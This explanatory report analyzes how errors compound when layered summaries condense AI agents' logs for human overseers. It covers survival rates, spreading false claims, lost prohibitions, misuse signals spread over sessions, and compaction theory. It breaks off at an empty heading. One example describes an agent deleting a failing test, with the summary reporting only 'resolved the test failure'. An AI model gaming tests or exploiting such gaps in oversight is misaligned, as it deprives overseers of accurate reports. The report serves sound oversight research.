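# Error Compounding in Recursive and Hierarchical Summarization for Oversight

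## How layered summaries work and why overseers use them

Recursive, or hierarchical, summarization condenses a text that is too long for the person who needs it. A person or program summarizes the text piece by piece, then summarizes the summaries, and repeats this until the result is short enough to read. Overseers of AI systems use it because these systems produce messages, code, test results and commentary faster than anyone can follow. Its weakness is error compounding. The writer of the second round sees only what the first round produced, so a fact that the first round left out cannot be recovered, and a false statement that it introduced looks like any other. Each further round can add losses of its own.

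### How much there is to read

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026 on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives the number as "over 30,000". An agent here is a language model that repeatedly picks an action and receives the result, sometimes for hours. Both reports draw on Anthropic's September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes oversight of agents' actions as one of three things to measure in public.

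By August, the agents that Anthropic employees direct interactively were working six hours for every hour of human work, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long an employee would need to read one week's output from their own agents at 250 words a minute. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives the results by department: 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. At that reading speed, 424 hours is about 6.4 million words, or 8.5 million tokens (the units of text that language models read and write) at the study's ratio of 0.75 words per token.

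These figures probably overstate the problem. Much of what agents write needs no human reader, such as abandoned drafts and code that automated tests can check, and Anthropic uses agents more heavily than most firms do. But even a tenth of the 424 hours would fill a working week, and the volume is growing elsewhere too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the median researcher's daily use of agents at $2,400 at list prices in October, 62% more than in September, though spending is only a rough measure of how much text agents produce. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes a general shift in the focus of oversight, from commands in conventional software to the allocation of attention with agents. Layered summaries are one way for overseers to ration their attention.

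### Trees and chains

The *record* is the raw material under oversight, such as an agent's full log of messages, actions and results. A *level* is one round of summarizing. The writer at level 1 reads the record, and the writer at the top level writes the summary the overseer reads. In a *summary tree*, separate writers (usually separate calls to one language model) summarize separate pieces of the record, and other writers merge those summaries, level by level, into one. The *fan-in* is the number of summaries combined in each merge.

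Suppose an overseer is responsible for 8,000 agent sessions. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines a session as a continuous period of interaction between an agent and either a user or the process that directs the agent. A model writes one summary per session, then merges the summaries 20 at a time, which gives 400, then 20, then 1. If every summary is 200 words long and the overseer reads 250 words a minute, reading all 8,000 would take about 107 hours. Reading the 400 would take 5 hours and 20 minutes, the 20 would take 16 minutes, and the final summary would take 48 seconds.

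| Level | Input to each summary | Summaries written | Time to read them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the record of one session | 8,000 | 107 hours |
| 2 | 20 summaries from level 1 | 400 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| 3 | 20 summaries from level 2 | 20 | 16 minutes |
| 4 | 20 summaries from level 3 | 1 | under a minute |

An event in a single session reaches the final page only if four levels of summary include it: the summary of its own session, then those that cover 20 sessions, 400 sessions and all 8,000. The upper levels exist because the session summaries alone would take more than two working weeks to read. An overseer who has 15 minutes can stop at level 3, where each summary covers 400 sessions, and avoid the losses from the last round of summarizing.

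The *survival rate* of an item (an event, a number, a warning) is the probability that a level's output states it correctly, given that the level's input did. This rate can vary by item and by level. A crash that stopped a session for two hours is more likely to survive than a one-line remark about a skipped check. The remark's survival rate may also differ between level 1, where the summarizer has to find it in a raw log, and level 4, where the summarizer has to keep it while merging 20 tidy paragraphs.

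A *summary chain* keeps one running summary instead of separate branches. Whenever new material arrives, the writer reads it together with the old summary and writes a replacement. A chain that takes in 20 sessions at a time needs 400 rounds to cover 8,000 sessions. Material from the first batch has to survive all 400 rounds, while material from the last batch has to survive only one. The average is about 200, compared with four for every session in the tree.

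An advantage of chains is that the summarizer has a summary of earlier events, so it can connect an odd file access today with a request from last week. A level 1 summarizer in a tree sees only one session. The two designs can also be combined. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) used a tree to summarize whole novels, but also gave the model summaries of the preceding passages with each new passage.

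Chains also arise unintentionally. A language model can attend to only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long-running agent fills that window, the software around it can replace the working history with a summary so that the agent can continue, a process called *context compaction*. If the same agent later writes its own session report from what remains in the window, the material at the bottom of the tree has already been summarized in a chain.

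### Omission and distortion

An *omission* is an item in a level's input that is missing from its output. Most omissions are intended. Merging 20 equally long summaries into one of the same length discards 95% of the words, and the final page in the example has one word for every 40 sessions. The number of omissions is therefore a poor measure of a summary's quality.

An omission is harmful if the overseer's decision depends on the missing item, so the same summary can serve one reader and fail another. For example, an agent asked to fix a failing software test might delete the test instead and note the deletion in its log. If the session summary reads only "resolved the test failure", it is enough for a manager counting the tickets the agents closed that week, but an engineer deciding whether to release the software needs to know that the test was deleted. The writer at each level has to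 know the reader's question in advance, but overseers often learn it later, such as when an incident in March makes them reread the reports from February.

A *distortion* is a statement in a summary that the summary's input contradicts or does not support. Distortions include invented facts and statements that drop a qualification. For example, if a session summary reads "all tests passed except two, which the agent skipped" and the merged summary reads "all tests passed", the merged summary is false even though every word of it comes from the session summary.

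An overseer with access to the whole tree can find a distortion by tracing the distorted claim down to the text it summarizes. Wu and colleagues list this as an advantage of their method, at least for relatively isolated facts. An omission leaves no claim to trace, so a person has to pick a summary and compare it with the record beneath it, which this report calls a *spot check*. This only works if the record beneath the chosen summary contains something important.

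### What overseers use the summaries for

One use of layered summaries is to help people judge or train a model. A person who cannot read a whole book, or a whole research project, can still compare two summaries of it with the help of summaries of its parts. Wu and colleagues estimated that collecting such judgments from people who had read the entire book, without the lower summaries, would cost more than 50 times as much per data point. A single error at this stage spoils one judgment among thousands. Scattered errors partly cancel out, but errors that lean in one direction do not. If the lower summaries regularly leave out a certain kind of flaw, the judges will reward work that contains it, and the model will learn to produce such work.

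The idea of overseeing a large task through its parts came out of this kind of research. In 2018, Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed iterated amplification, and Jan Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modeling. Both schemes repeatedly split a task that is too hard for a person to judge until a person can judge the pieces, then use the answers to the smaller tasks to help with the larger ones. Christiano and Leike managed the OpenAI team of Wu and colleagues, who name the two proposals as their direct inspiration. Christiano's group had tried its scheme only on simple algorithmic tasks, and it remained an open question how many natural tasks can be divided this way.

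A second use is searching a very large number of sessions for misuse by people or by the agents themselves. Mint reports that Anthropic's monitoring system, for example, flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 to humans. Only one session in 8,000 may matter, and a summary that misses it is useless for this purpose even if it describes the other 7,999 accurately.

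Some misuse appears only as a *distributed signal*, a pattern visible only across many pieces of the record. For example, a user might ask for the parts of a harmful procedure over 40 sessions, with each request harmless by itself. Nothing about an ordinary chemistry question warrants a mention in a level 1 summary, so by level 2 the pieces that would have formed the pattern are gone. Comparing each summary with its immediate input would not reveal a serious mistake.

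The third use is to keep a manager informed about delegated work. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*, reports that Anthropic employees without supervisory roles increasingly act as managers of several agents, and that the share of their interactive Claude sessions spent on this "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22%. They build visibility tools to follow what the agents do, as Wilmers and colleagues describe, and some delegate part of the managing to another agent. An *orchestrator* is an agent that assigns work to other agents and receives their reports. A person who reads only the orchestrator's report is at level 2 or higher.

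A manager needs to know what is finished, what is in doubt and what needs a decision, so dropped qualifications do the most damage here. Reports can also be hard to rank by importance. An engineer whom Hochstein quotes from the Anthropic study compares the agents' requests to a scene in which an unopened juice box and a bleeding finger cause equal alarm. If every report at the lowest level sounds equally urgent, the writer at the next level has little basis for choosing what to keep. These lowest-level reports are also often self-assessments, because the agent that did the work writes them.

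### What longer context windows change

Wu and colleagues used a model with a 2,048-token window. Each merge typically combined 10 to 13 summaries, and a long book needed several levels. A million-token window lets each merge combine far more summaries. The 8,000 session summaries in the example, at 200 words each, come to about 2.1 million tokens. They fit in three windows, and one more merge joins the three results, giving three levels instead of four. At 90 words each, all 8,000 would fit in one window and two levels would be enough, but the shorter summaries would leave out more at level 1.

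That helps, but the record is still too large. The weekly output of one Anthropic engineer's agents, at 8.5 million tokens, would fill more than eight such windows, and an overseer may be responsible for the agents of many engineers. Window size also only partly determines how a system handles long work. Chen and colleagues separate three properties that the literature often conflates and that can vary independently: how much text a model can attend to at once, how many steps a task requires, and whether a system keeps information from one session to the next. Software can get a model with a short window through a long task by summarizing aggressively, at some risk to correctness, and a system with an enormous window can still start every session with no information from earlier ones.

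The human reader still has only a few minutes. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, or 50 hours of reading, so a person or a model has to compress the text, and a wide merge does more of that compression in one step. In the three-level version of the example, about 2,700 summaries become one, where the original tree turned 20 into one. An item is rewritten fewer times but competes with far more material each time. The change protects the item only if it is more likely to survive the wide merge than to survive all the narrow merges that the wide one replaces. Wide merges are also harder to check. A person would have to read for about 36 hours to compare one with its input, versus 16 minutes for a merge of 20.

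## Theory of how errors build up from level to level

The simplest model of a summary tree assumes that each level keeps an item it receives with the same probability s, called the survival rate. An item that appears in only one place in the record, such as an agent's note that it deleted a failing test, has to pass L levels in turn, so it reaches the top with probability s^L. With a survival rate of 95% and four levels, that probability is 0.95^4, or about 81%, so the overseer never learns of about one such item in five.

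| Survival rate per level | Reach the top after 4 levels | Reach the top after 10 levels | Levels until half the items are gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 96% | 90% | 69 |
| 95% | 81% | 60% | 14 |
| 90% | 66% | 35% | 7 |
| 80% | 41% | 11% | 4 |

The economist Oliver Williamson used the same formula in a 1967 model of firms, and Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied it to agents that work on long tasks. If an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake at any point in a task, its success rate falls exponentially with the task's length, and the tasks it can complete 80% of the time are about a third as long as those it can complete half the time. The same ratio applies to levels in a tree. At a 95% survival rate per level, a tree can have four levels before survival drops below 80%, and 13 before it drops below half.

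Multiplying the rates applies the chain rule of probability, and it works just as well when each level has a different rate. For example, rates of 99%, 95%, 90% and 80% give 68% overall. Using a single rate assumes that all levels and all items are alike, that the item has only one source, and that a lost item stays lost. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) gives the geometric shape some support, finding that it fit agents' performance on long tasks better than a straight line or a threshold in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, performance dropped sharply, with strong models near perfect up to a critical length. If summarizing has similar drops, a good result at four levels is weak evidence about the result at ten.

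An item with several sources is more likely to reach the overseer than the formula implies. Suppose three sessions mention the same skipped check, in branches that join only at the top of four levels, and each mention has a 60% chance of surviving each level. A single mention would reach the overseer 13% of the time. With three, at least one survives the first three levels 52% of the time, and the final summary has a 60% chance of including it, so the overseer sees the item 31% of the time. More copies cannot raise that above 60%, because they all pass through the same final summary, unless the repetition makes the summarizer more likely to keep the item.

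The formula also doesn't specify whether items disappear independently or together. If ten warnings each have an independent 81% chance of surviving, all ten reach the overseer only 13% of the time, but at least one almost certainly does. If the ten always survive or disappear together, there is a 19% chance that the overseer receives none of them. In a test of repeated compaction, *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) presented ten facts once and then deleted their source. Without a separate memory store, 106 of the later summaries contained none of the facts and two contained all ten, which is closer to what we would expect if items disappear together.

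### Growth of unsupported claims

Distortions accumulate by similar arithmetic. Suppose that a share f of the statements in every summary has no support in that summary's input. The other statements repeat the input faithfully, including any distortions from the levels below. After L levels, the share of statements that still agree with the record is (1 − f)^L, and the unsupported share is 1 − (1 − f)^L. At f = 4%, the unsupported share is 4% after one level, 8% after two, 12% after three and 15% after four.

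A final summary with 20 statements would therefore contain about three that the record does not support. Someone who compares it with the level 3 summaries would find about one of the three, because the other two match those summaries.

This calculation assumes that summarizers keep false and true statements equally often and never correct a false one. It also ignores false statements that lead to further false conclusions. Writers with fresh evidence do sometimes correct errors. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) studied chains of eight agents, each of which played one round of a game with hidden rules and left a 300-character note for the next. For the two strongest models, the next note corrected a wrongly stated rule 16% and 20% of the time and repeated it 60% and 49% of the time. In a tree, the upper levels get no new observations, so a correction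 depends on another branch happening to contradict the claim.

### Unequal survival

The least realistic assumption is that all items survive at the same rate. Suppose half the items in a record survive each level at a rate of 99% and the other half at 60%. The mean rate is 79.5%, which implies that 40% of items reach the top after four levels. In fact 55% do, because 96% of the sturdy half and 13% of the fragile half survive. Averaging the rates first exaggerates the total loss and hides the fact that most of the lost items are fragile ones. An overseer who knows only that 55% of items reach the top would greatly overestimate a fragile item's chances.

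The mixture also makes the upper levels look more reliable than the lower ones. Among the items reaching each level, the average survival rate is 79.5% at level 1, 84% at level 2, 89% at level 3 and 92% at level 4, even though the summarizers are all equally good. The rate rises because most of the fragile items are gone by level 4, and the sturdy ones that remain are easy to keep.

Demographers have known about this effect since the 1970s, and it has caused confusion about AI agents too. Later analyses of the data behind Ord's model suggested that an agent's risk of failure declines as a task goes on, and Ord revised his view to match. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that a mix of easier and harder tasks, each with constant risk, would produce the same curve, and that only repeated runs of the same task can distinguish the two explanations. The equivalent test for summaries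 is to summarize the same record many times and count how often each item survives, rather than pooling all items into one rate.

Some recent papers indicate which items summaries are likely to lose. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) reports that summaries passed between agents keep the facts the next agent needs but drop the markers that restrict how it may use them. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) describes a milder version, in which the summary still mentions that an approval is missing but no longer states that the next agent must obtain it before sending anything. Such restrictions and requirements matter more to an overseer than to an agent trying to finish a task. If summarizers learn to keep what the task needs, the average survival rate will overstate how much of the information needed for oversight survives.

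Mechanical cuts also cause systematic losses. Agent software often trims long outputs or old messages before a model reads them, and *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) points out that the loss depends on how the cutting rule interacts with the shape of the data. For example, a rule that keeps only the start of a long test report will always drop a failure at the end.

### Competition for space

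If each level compresses the text 10 to 1, three levels reduce a million words to 1,000. With so little space, the share of items that survive depends on what else is in the input as well as on the summarizer.

The tree for 8,000 sessions has a fan-in of 20. If each summary has room for ten important items and one session in 100 contains something the overseer needs to know, a level 2 summary covers an average of 0.2 such items, a level 3 summary covers four, and the top summary covers 80. Even a perfect summarizer has to drop 70 of those 80, so the survival rate at the top level cannot exceed 12.5%. A majority vote among several summarizers would not raise that limit. If only one session in 1,000 matters, there are eight items and all of them fit, so tests in weeks with few important sessions would be a poor guide to how the tree performs in weeks with many.

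In *What to Keep, What to Forget*, Colaco and Lahjouji (2026) use information theory to derive a lower bound on such losses. They treat a compressed memory as B bits from which a reader must later answer a question. If the answer has an entropy of H bits (its uncertainty before anyone reads the memory), then by Fano's inequality the reader errs with probability at least (H − B − 1) / log₂ N, where N is the number of possible answers.

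For example, identifying the one session among 8,000 equally likely ones that contains an incident takes 13 bits. If a summary contains only five bits about which session it was, Fano's inequality gives an error rate of at least 54%. The real error rate would be much higher, because five bits can narrow the search only to a block of 250 sessions, and a guess within that block is wrong 249 times out of 250. Fano's inequality can therefore prove that a summary contains too little information, but not that it contains enough.

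Competition also affects the growth of unsupported claims, because a false claim can be more striking than a true one. Almost any summary would include "the agent deleted the customer database" before "the agent updated the documentation". Suppose 1,000 statements enter level 2, of which 40 are false, and the summarizers keep 5% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. They keep 48 true statements and four false ones, so 7.7% are false before counting any new errors. If the summarizers also distort 4% of the statements they keep, the false share rises to 11%.

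In general, if w is how often summarizers keep a false claim relative to a true one, and x is the share of false claims in the input, the share in the output is f + (1 − f) × wx / (1 − x + wx). The table gives the results for f = 4%.

| Level | False claims kept half as often as true ones | Kept equally often | Kept twice as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 6% | 8% | 11% |
| 3 | 7% | 12% | 24% |
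| 4 | 7% | 15% | 41% |

When summarizers keep false claims half as often as true ones, perhaps because other inputs contradict them, the share of false claims levels off at 8% as the tree gets deeper. In general, the limit is f / (1 − w) if w is less than 1 − f. Above that point, the share climbs toward 100%. In a deep tree, a modest ability to recognize false claims therefore helps more than a somewhat lower rate of new ones. Halving f to 2% without that ability still gives 8% at four levels, and the share keeps growing after that.

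### Why later levels cannot recover what is gone

A higher-level summarizer that reads only the summaries below it cannot recover what they omit, however good it is. Suppose an agent ran every test in one session and skipped two in another, and both session summaries read "tests passed". The level 2 summarizer receives the same text in both cases, so nothing it writes can depend on the difference. Chai, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *KVMEM* that a lossy summary gives the same text for at least two different histories, so no reader of that text can answer a question that depends on how those histories differ.

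The general theorem is the data-processing inequality, which applies to sequences in which each step depends only on the one before it, such as a record, a summary of the record, and a summary of that summary. The second summary can't have more mutual information with the record than the first does, where mutual information is the number of bits of uncertainty about the record that a summary removes. *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes the effect on a reader's beliefs, which become an average over all the histories that fit the summary. If 2% of the sessions marked "tests passed" actually skipped some tests, an overseer who sees only that label can do no better than give each session a 2% chance of having skipped some, however hard they think about it.

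The inequality does not apply when a later level can read something other than the summaries below it. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) tests one such technique, *re-grounding*, which gives each later stage of a pipeline the original problem along with the previous stage's output. Looking up the record for a doubtful item also gives a level information from outside the summaries.

The inequality also describes an ideal reader, while real readers make poor use of long texts. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) notes that messages between agents cannot contain more information than the text they came from, but may lead to better answers when a model uses that text badly enough. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) formalizes this with two penalties, one for failures caused by a long input and one for failures caused by missing information. It measures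 both in logarithms of the success probability, so the penalties from successive handoffs can be added instead of multiplying probabilities. A merge can therefore help an overseer who has 15 minutes, even though it removes information.

### Signals spread over many sessions

A distributed signal has no survival rate at level 1, because no single session contains it. Suppose one user in 1,000 is assembling something harmful, and an unusual file request appears in 30% of such users' sessions and 10% of ordinary users' sessions. Seeing the request in one session triples the odds that the user is assembling something harmful, which raises the probability from 0.1% to 0.3%. That is still too low to justify including the request in a 200-word summary.

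If 12 of one user's 40 sessions contain such a request, the odds rise by a factor of about 470, assuming the sessions are independent. The probability that this user is doing something wrong is then about one in three, which easily justifies a closer look. But level 2 receives 40 accurate summaries that do not mention the requests, so it cannot count them. Liu offers the same explanation for why the chains of agents were slow to learn rules that take several rounds to see. Each agent's note left out observations the agent could not interpret on its own, so later agents could not compare them with theirs.

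The tree structure does not cause this failure. A similar problem arises in sensor networks, where many sensors each make a weak observation and intermediate nodes must compress what they pass on. Tay, Tsitsiklis and Win (2008), in *Data Fusion Trees for Detection*, studied trees of bounded height whose sensors make independent observations of the same kind. They proved that the probability of missing a real signal falls exponentially with the number of nodes, often as fast as if every sensor reported directly to the top. In many of these trees, each intermediate node needs to send only one bit.

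Such a network succeeds because its designers chose one question in advance and built every node for it. In the example, each session summary would record yes or no for whether the unusual request appeared, and each merge would add up the answers. The merges would have to keep a separate count for each user, since a tree that merges sessions by time would scatter one user's 40 sessions over many branches.

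Counts are the simplest example of a mergeable summary. *The SpaceSaving± Family of Algorithms for Data Streams with Bounded Deletions* (2023) defines summaries as mergeable if two can be combined into one of the same size, with the same error guarantee as if a single summary had processed all the data. Errors then do not build up with depth. This property takes some care to achieve even for simple statistics. According to *A High-Performance Algorithm for Identifying Frequent Items in Data Streams* (2017), the analysis of an older method for merging lists of frequent items could not rule out that the error tripled with every merge. The 2017 paper fixed this with a different procedure and a tighter proof.

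Prose summaries have no comparable guarantee, because nobody has specified which questions they must answer. An overseer can add counts of known warning signs to them, but a pattern that nobody thought to count will still disappear at level 1.

### Depth in trees and chains

The number of levels in a tree grows very slowly with the number of sessions. Going from 8,000 sessions to 160,000 adds only one level to a tree with a fan-in of 20, but it lengthens the chain from 400 rounds to 8,000. If 95% of items survive each round, an item from the first of 400 batches has about a one-in-a-billion chance of reaching the end of the chain. The average chance over all batches is under 5%, compared with 81% in the tree. The chain would have to keep 99.95% of items per round for its oldest items to match the tree's survival rate.

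This comparison makes chains look worse than they are, because the two designs need not have the same survival rate. A writer who adds a little new material to a running summary can leave most old sentences untouched, while every merge in the tree discards most of its input. Both final summaries are also 200 words long, so if space is the main constraint, they hold about the same number of items. The chain tends to lose the oldest items, while the tree spreads its losses more evenly.

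New material can also restore facts that a chain of summaries has lost. If each round keeps a share s of the correct facts and supplies a share g of the missing ones, the share of facts in the summary settles at g / (g + 1 − s). For one of the strongest models in Liu's experiment, s was 89% and g was 14%, which gives 56%. The notes leveled off at about 50%. The formula works there because every round of a game could reveal the same rules again. For an incident that happened once, g is zero, so lost facts are not restored.

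Results on narrower problems also favor trees. *Error Probability Bounds for Balanced Binary Relay Trees* (2011) reviews chains, in which each node combines its own observation with a message from the previous node. The error probability of a chain falls more slowly than exponentially as nodes are added, while it falls exponentially when all sensors report to one center. *SplineSketch* (2025) analyzes summaries that estimate the rank of a value in a large dataset. Ignoring constant factors, the worst-case merging error for a million items and a summary of size 1,000 is on the order of 1% of the items for a balanced tree and up to 100% for an unbalanced tree, of which a chain is the most extreme case.

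The difference is smaller in practice, at least on short tasks. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmentation as Synthesis*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to merge retrieved passages before using them to answer questions. Reducing 64 passages to four, one pair at a time, takes 60 merges, and in the worst case a single passage goes through all of them. Merging separate pairs in parallel cuts the maximum to four. On three datasets, this raised the answers' F1 score, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, by at least 4% with one merging method and by 0.5% to 1.5% with another. On a fourth, it lowered the score slightly. Few passages probably go through all 60 merges when pairs are merged one at a time.

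Compaction within a session adds depth to a summary tree. If an agent's software compacted its history five times before the agent wrote its session report, the earliest events go through nine rounds of summarization in all. If each round keeps 95% of the events that reach it, 63% of the earliest events remain.

### Formal results on context compaction

*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), the first formal study of compaction, proves that compaction is equivalent to one-way communication, an old problem in computer science. In that problem, Alice has some data and sends Bob a single message. Bob then gets a question that Alice did not know and has to answer it from the message. The shortest summary that answers a set of questions within a given error rate is exactly as long as the shortest message that would let Bob do the same, so decades of results about one-way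 communication apply to compaction.

One consequence is that a summary must keep nearly all the relevant information to answer some simple questions. Suppose an agent records which outside software packages a project uses, its software later compacts that history, and someone then asks whether any of the packages are on a new list of vulnerable ones. The answer is only yes or no, but the list could name any package, so the summary has to identify every package the project uses. That takes about as much space as storing the set uncompressed. Overseers who learn their question after the summaries are written are in the same position as Bob.

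Colaco and Lahjouji estimate that a summary written without knowing the question needs extra bits roughly equal to the question's entropy. This estimate is far too low for some questions. For example, a reader might ask whether a particular one of a million web addresses was on a list of 15,000. The question has an entropy of at most 20 bits, and a writer who knew it could answer with one bit. A writer who didn't know it would need about 100,000 bits in the worst case, by the bound that Tirmazi and colleagues cite, for a summary that never misses an address on the list and wrongly reports at most 1% of the others.

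Tirmazi and colleagues also tested Anthropic's compaction service, with the model Claude Opus 4.8, on this kind of task. They put 15,000 web addresses in the model's context, told it to expect only questions about whether an address was on the list, and triggered compaction. The resulting summaries were about 1,800 characters long and described the list in general terms. Over three runs, the model then answered 51% to 56% of the questions wrongly, no better than guessing. A Bloom filter, which is a data structure designed for such questions, would err on about a third of them at the same size. With the full list still in its context, the model erred on 2%. The test shows how far a written summary can fall short of what its size allows, even when the writer knows the type of question. However, prose is poorly suited to this task, and few overseers would expect a summary to preserve 15,000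 addresses.

The paper proves little about repeated compaction. Each compaction works on the output of the one before, so a question that one compaction makes unanswerable stays unanswerable. The paper lists how quickly errors grow after that as an open problem. It also explains that deployed agents accept repeated compaction because summarizing an 800,000-token history afresh for each query would cost about $13 with the model Claude Fable 5 and take at least 26 minutes.

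Colaco and Lahjouji predict, but do not prove, that errors grow faster than in proportion to the number of compactions. The survival formula implies that they grow more slowly than that. At a 95% survival rate per level, the first level removes five items out of 100 and the fourth removes 4.3, because fewer are left to lose. For losses to accelerate, the survival rate would have to fall from level to level, or the facts would need several copies, so that early losses do no harm and later ones remove the last copy. Their experiment on a small model (1.5 billion parameters) found heavy losses from repeated summarizing but did not establish how those losses grow with the number of compactions.

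### What depends on measured rates

The results of these models are sensitive to their inputs, which have to be measured separately. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) reports that most language models kept 92% to 100% of the values they had computed after each rewrite of their memory. If those are survival rates per rewrite, between 19% and 100% of the values would remain after 20 rewrites. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), the GPT models' summaries omitted an average of more than one of three categories of prohibited behavior from the first compaction on, which puts the survival rate of a prohibition below two-thirds. The tasks differ, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but a survival rate measured on computed values clearly cannot be assumed to hold for prohibitions.

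Measuring only what reaches the top is not enough either. If 55% of items survive four levels, every item might have an 86% chance of surviving each level, or half might have a 99% chance and the other half 60%. After two more levels, 40% of items would survive in the first case and 49% in the second, where only 5% of the fragile half would survive. Distinguishing these cases requires counting the surviving items by type at each level.

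Those counts are hardest to get for the items that matter most. If one session in 8,000 contains misuse, a sample of ordinary sessions will have almost no examples, and people may never learn about misuse that the summaries missed. A usable estimate requires planting known items in the record and checking at each level whether the summaries still include them.

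## Experiments with books and long documents summarized in levels

Books are a convenient test for layered summaries because a person can read the whole book and then judge the final summary. In 2021, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarize novels in layers. Later experiments kept the layered structure but dropped the special training, since newer models could follow written instructions.

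### OpenAI's experiment with novels

A fixed program cut each book into passages of about 600 tokens, preferably at chapter breaks or blank lines. An average book had about 200 passages. The model summarized each passage in at most 128 tokens (level 1), then merged these summaries 10 to 13 at a time, which left about 20 summaries (level 2). Later merges combined up to eight summaries, so a typical book had two or three summaries at level 3 and one at level 4. The paper numbers heights from zero at the bottom and depths from zero at the top, so its height 0 is level 1 and its depth 0 is the top level.

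Most tasks shortened the text by a factor of five to ten. Over the whole tree, about 120,000 tokens became at most 384, a ratio of more than 300 to 1.

Wu and colleagues used a single model to write the summaries at every level, which worked better than the separate models they had tried for levels 1 and 2. The model first learned to imitate summaries written by paid labelers. The labelers then compared pairs of the model's summaries, and a second model learned to predict their choices. Finally, reinforcement learning trained the summarizer to write summaries that the labelers would prefer.

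The final test used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the review site Goodreads, which were too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. Two labelers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and more than 15% scored 5. On average, its summaries were much worse than the labelers'.

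Ratings for whole books were also significantly lower than ratings for the summarizing tasks at any single level. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate from level to level. The drop is direct evidence of compounding, but it can't be converted into a survival rate because a rating is not a count of errors. The two kinds of rating are also not strictly comparable, since a labeler who has read the entire book can see faults that a labeler with only ten short summaries can't.

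Summaries of the six nonfiction books were rated much higher than those of most of the fiction, ranking 1st, 2nd, 4th, 5th, 7th and 11th of the 40 by average rating. Wu and colleagues had chosen novels because they expected them to be the hardest to summarize, since any one sentence of a story tends to describe something very small. Each entry in an agent's log also tends to describe something very small.

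Training on the upper levels didn't help. Models trained only on the start of each book (one level 2 summary and the passages below it) did about as well on whole books as models trained on full trees, and the last full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before. The team could not fully explain this. One likely cause is that labelers agreed less when the summaries they had to merge or judge were incoherent, so human feedback became less reliable at higher levels. Extra training at level 1 usually improved the ratings at level 2. If the same is true of other trees, training on the bottom level improves the summaries both there and at the level above.

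### Judging a level only against its own input

The labelers who judged a merge during training saw the lower summaries but not the passages beneath them, and were told to treat those summaries as true. They therefore counted a merged summary as accurate if it faithfully repeated a false statement from level 1, and didn't mark it down for coverage if it left out an event missing from its input. As a result, the final summary could be a poor account of the book even if the summary at every level was rated good against its own input.

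The training had the same limitation. The model received a separate reward for each summary, and the quality of the final summary did not affect the rewards for the summaries below it. If a level 1 summary dropped a detail that the final summary needed, the model was penalized only if a labeler who saw only that passage happened to find the detail important. Labelers in this position can teach a model to summarize passages well, but not which details the reader of the final summary will want.

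Wu and colleagues saw the problem and would have preferred to let the judge go back to the original text, using the lower summaries only as an aid. They expected this to help most when the inputs were contradictory or confusing. They decided against it because their models could read only 2,048 tokens at a time and because it would have complicated their software and the labelers' work.

Context length is mostly no longer an obstacle, since a million-token window holds several novels, but the labelers' time is still limited. Reading one book took them more than 12 hours on average, so a human judge can look up only a few doubtful statements. An overseer who audits a summary tree must also choose what to check. Comparing each summary with its immediate input takes little time, but it measures only the errors introduced at that level and misses those carried up from lower levels.

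### Passages without their context

In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model had only the passage and some earlier summaries, and it wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage".

The level 2 summarizer would have no evidence that this is wrong. It would also be likely to keep the error, because a marriage proposal matters more to the plot of a novel than a dance does. Missing context can thus produce false claims that summarizers are more likely to keep than true ones, and this is when false claims multiply fastest.

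A level 1 summary can omit details that only later context shows to be important. For example, a detail near the start of a mystery may look trivial until the last chapter, so the summary of the early text leaves it out. A signal can also be distributed across a book. Wu and colleagues describe affection or resentment that builds up through small hints, each too minor for a chapter summary.

Randomly moving the places where the program cut the text changed the final summaries significantly, even when the model was set to always pick its most likely output. Some statements in a final summary therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of cuts. Comparing two trees built from the same log with different cuts would be a simple way to find these statements.

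The model sometimes filled gaps with what it had learned in training. In a version of *Harry Potter* with changed names, it replaced "you-know-who" with "Voldemort", although the altered text gave him another name. Its summary of a prequel to *The Hunger Games* mentioned characters from the main trilogy who do not appear in the prequel. This is an exception to the rule that upper levels cannot recover what lower levels lost, but it is not reassuring for oversight, because a model that has not been trained on an agent session can only fill gaps with what usually happens in such sessions.

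Tests on well-known books are also unreliable because models can answer from memory. When Wu and colleagues asked GPT-3 questions about books and films, it did extremely well without reading any summary. Later researchers therefore looked for newly published books.

### What the last merge costs

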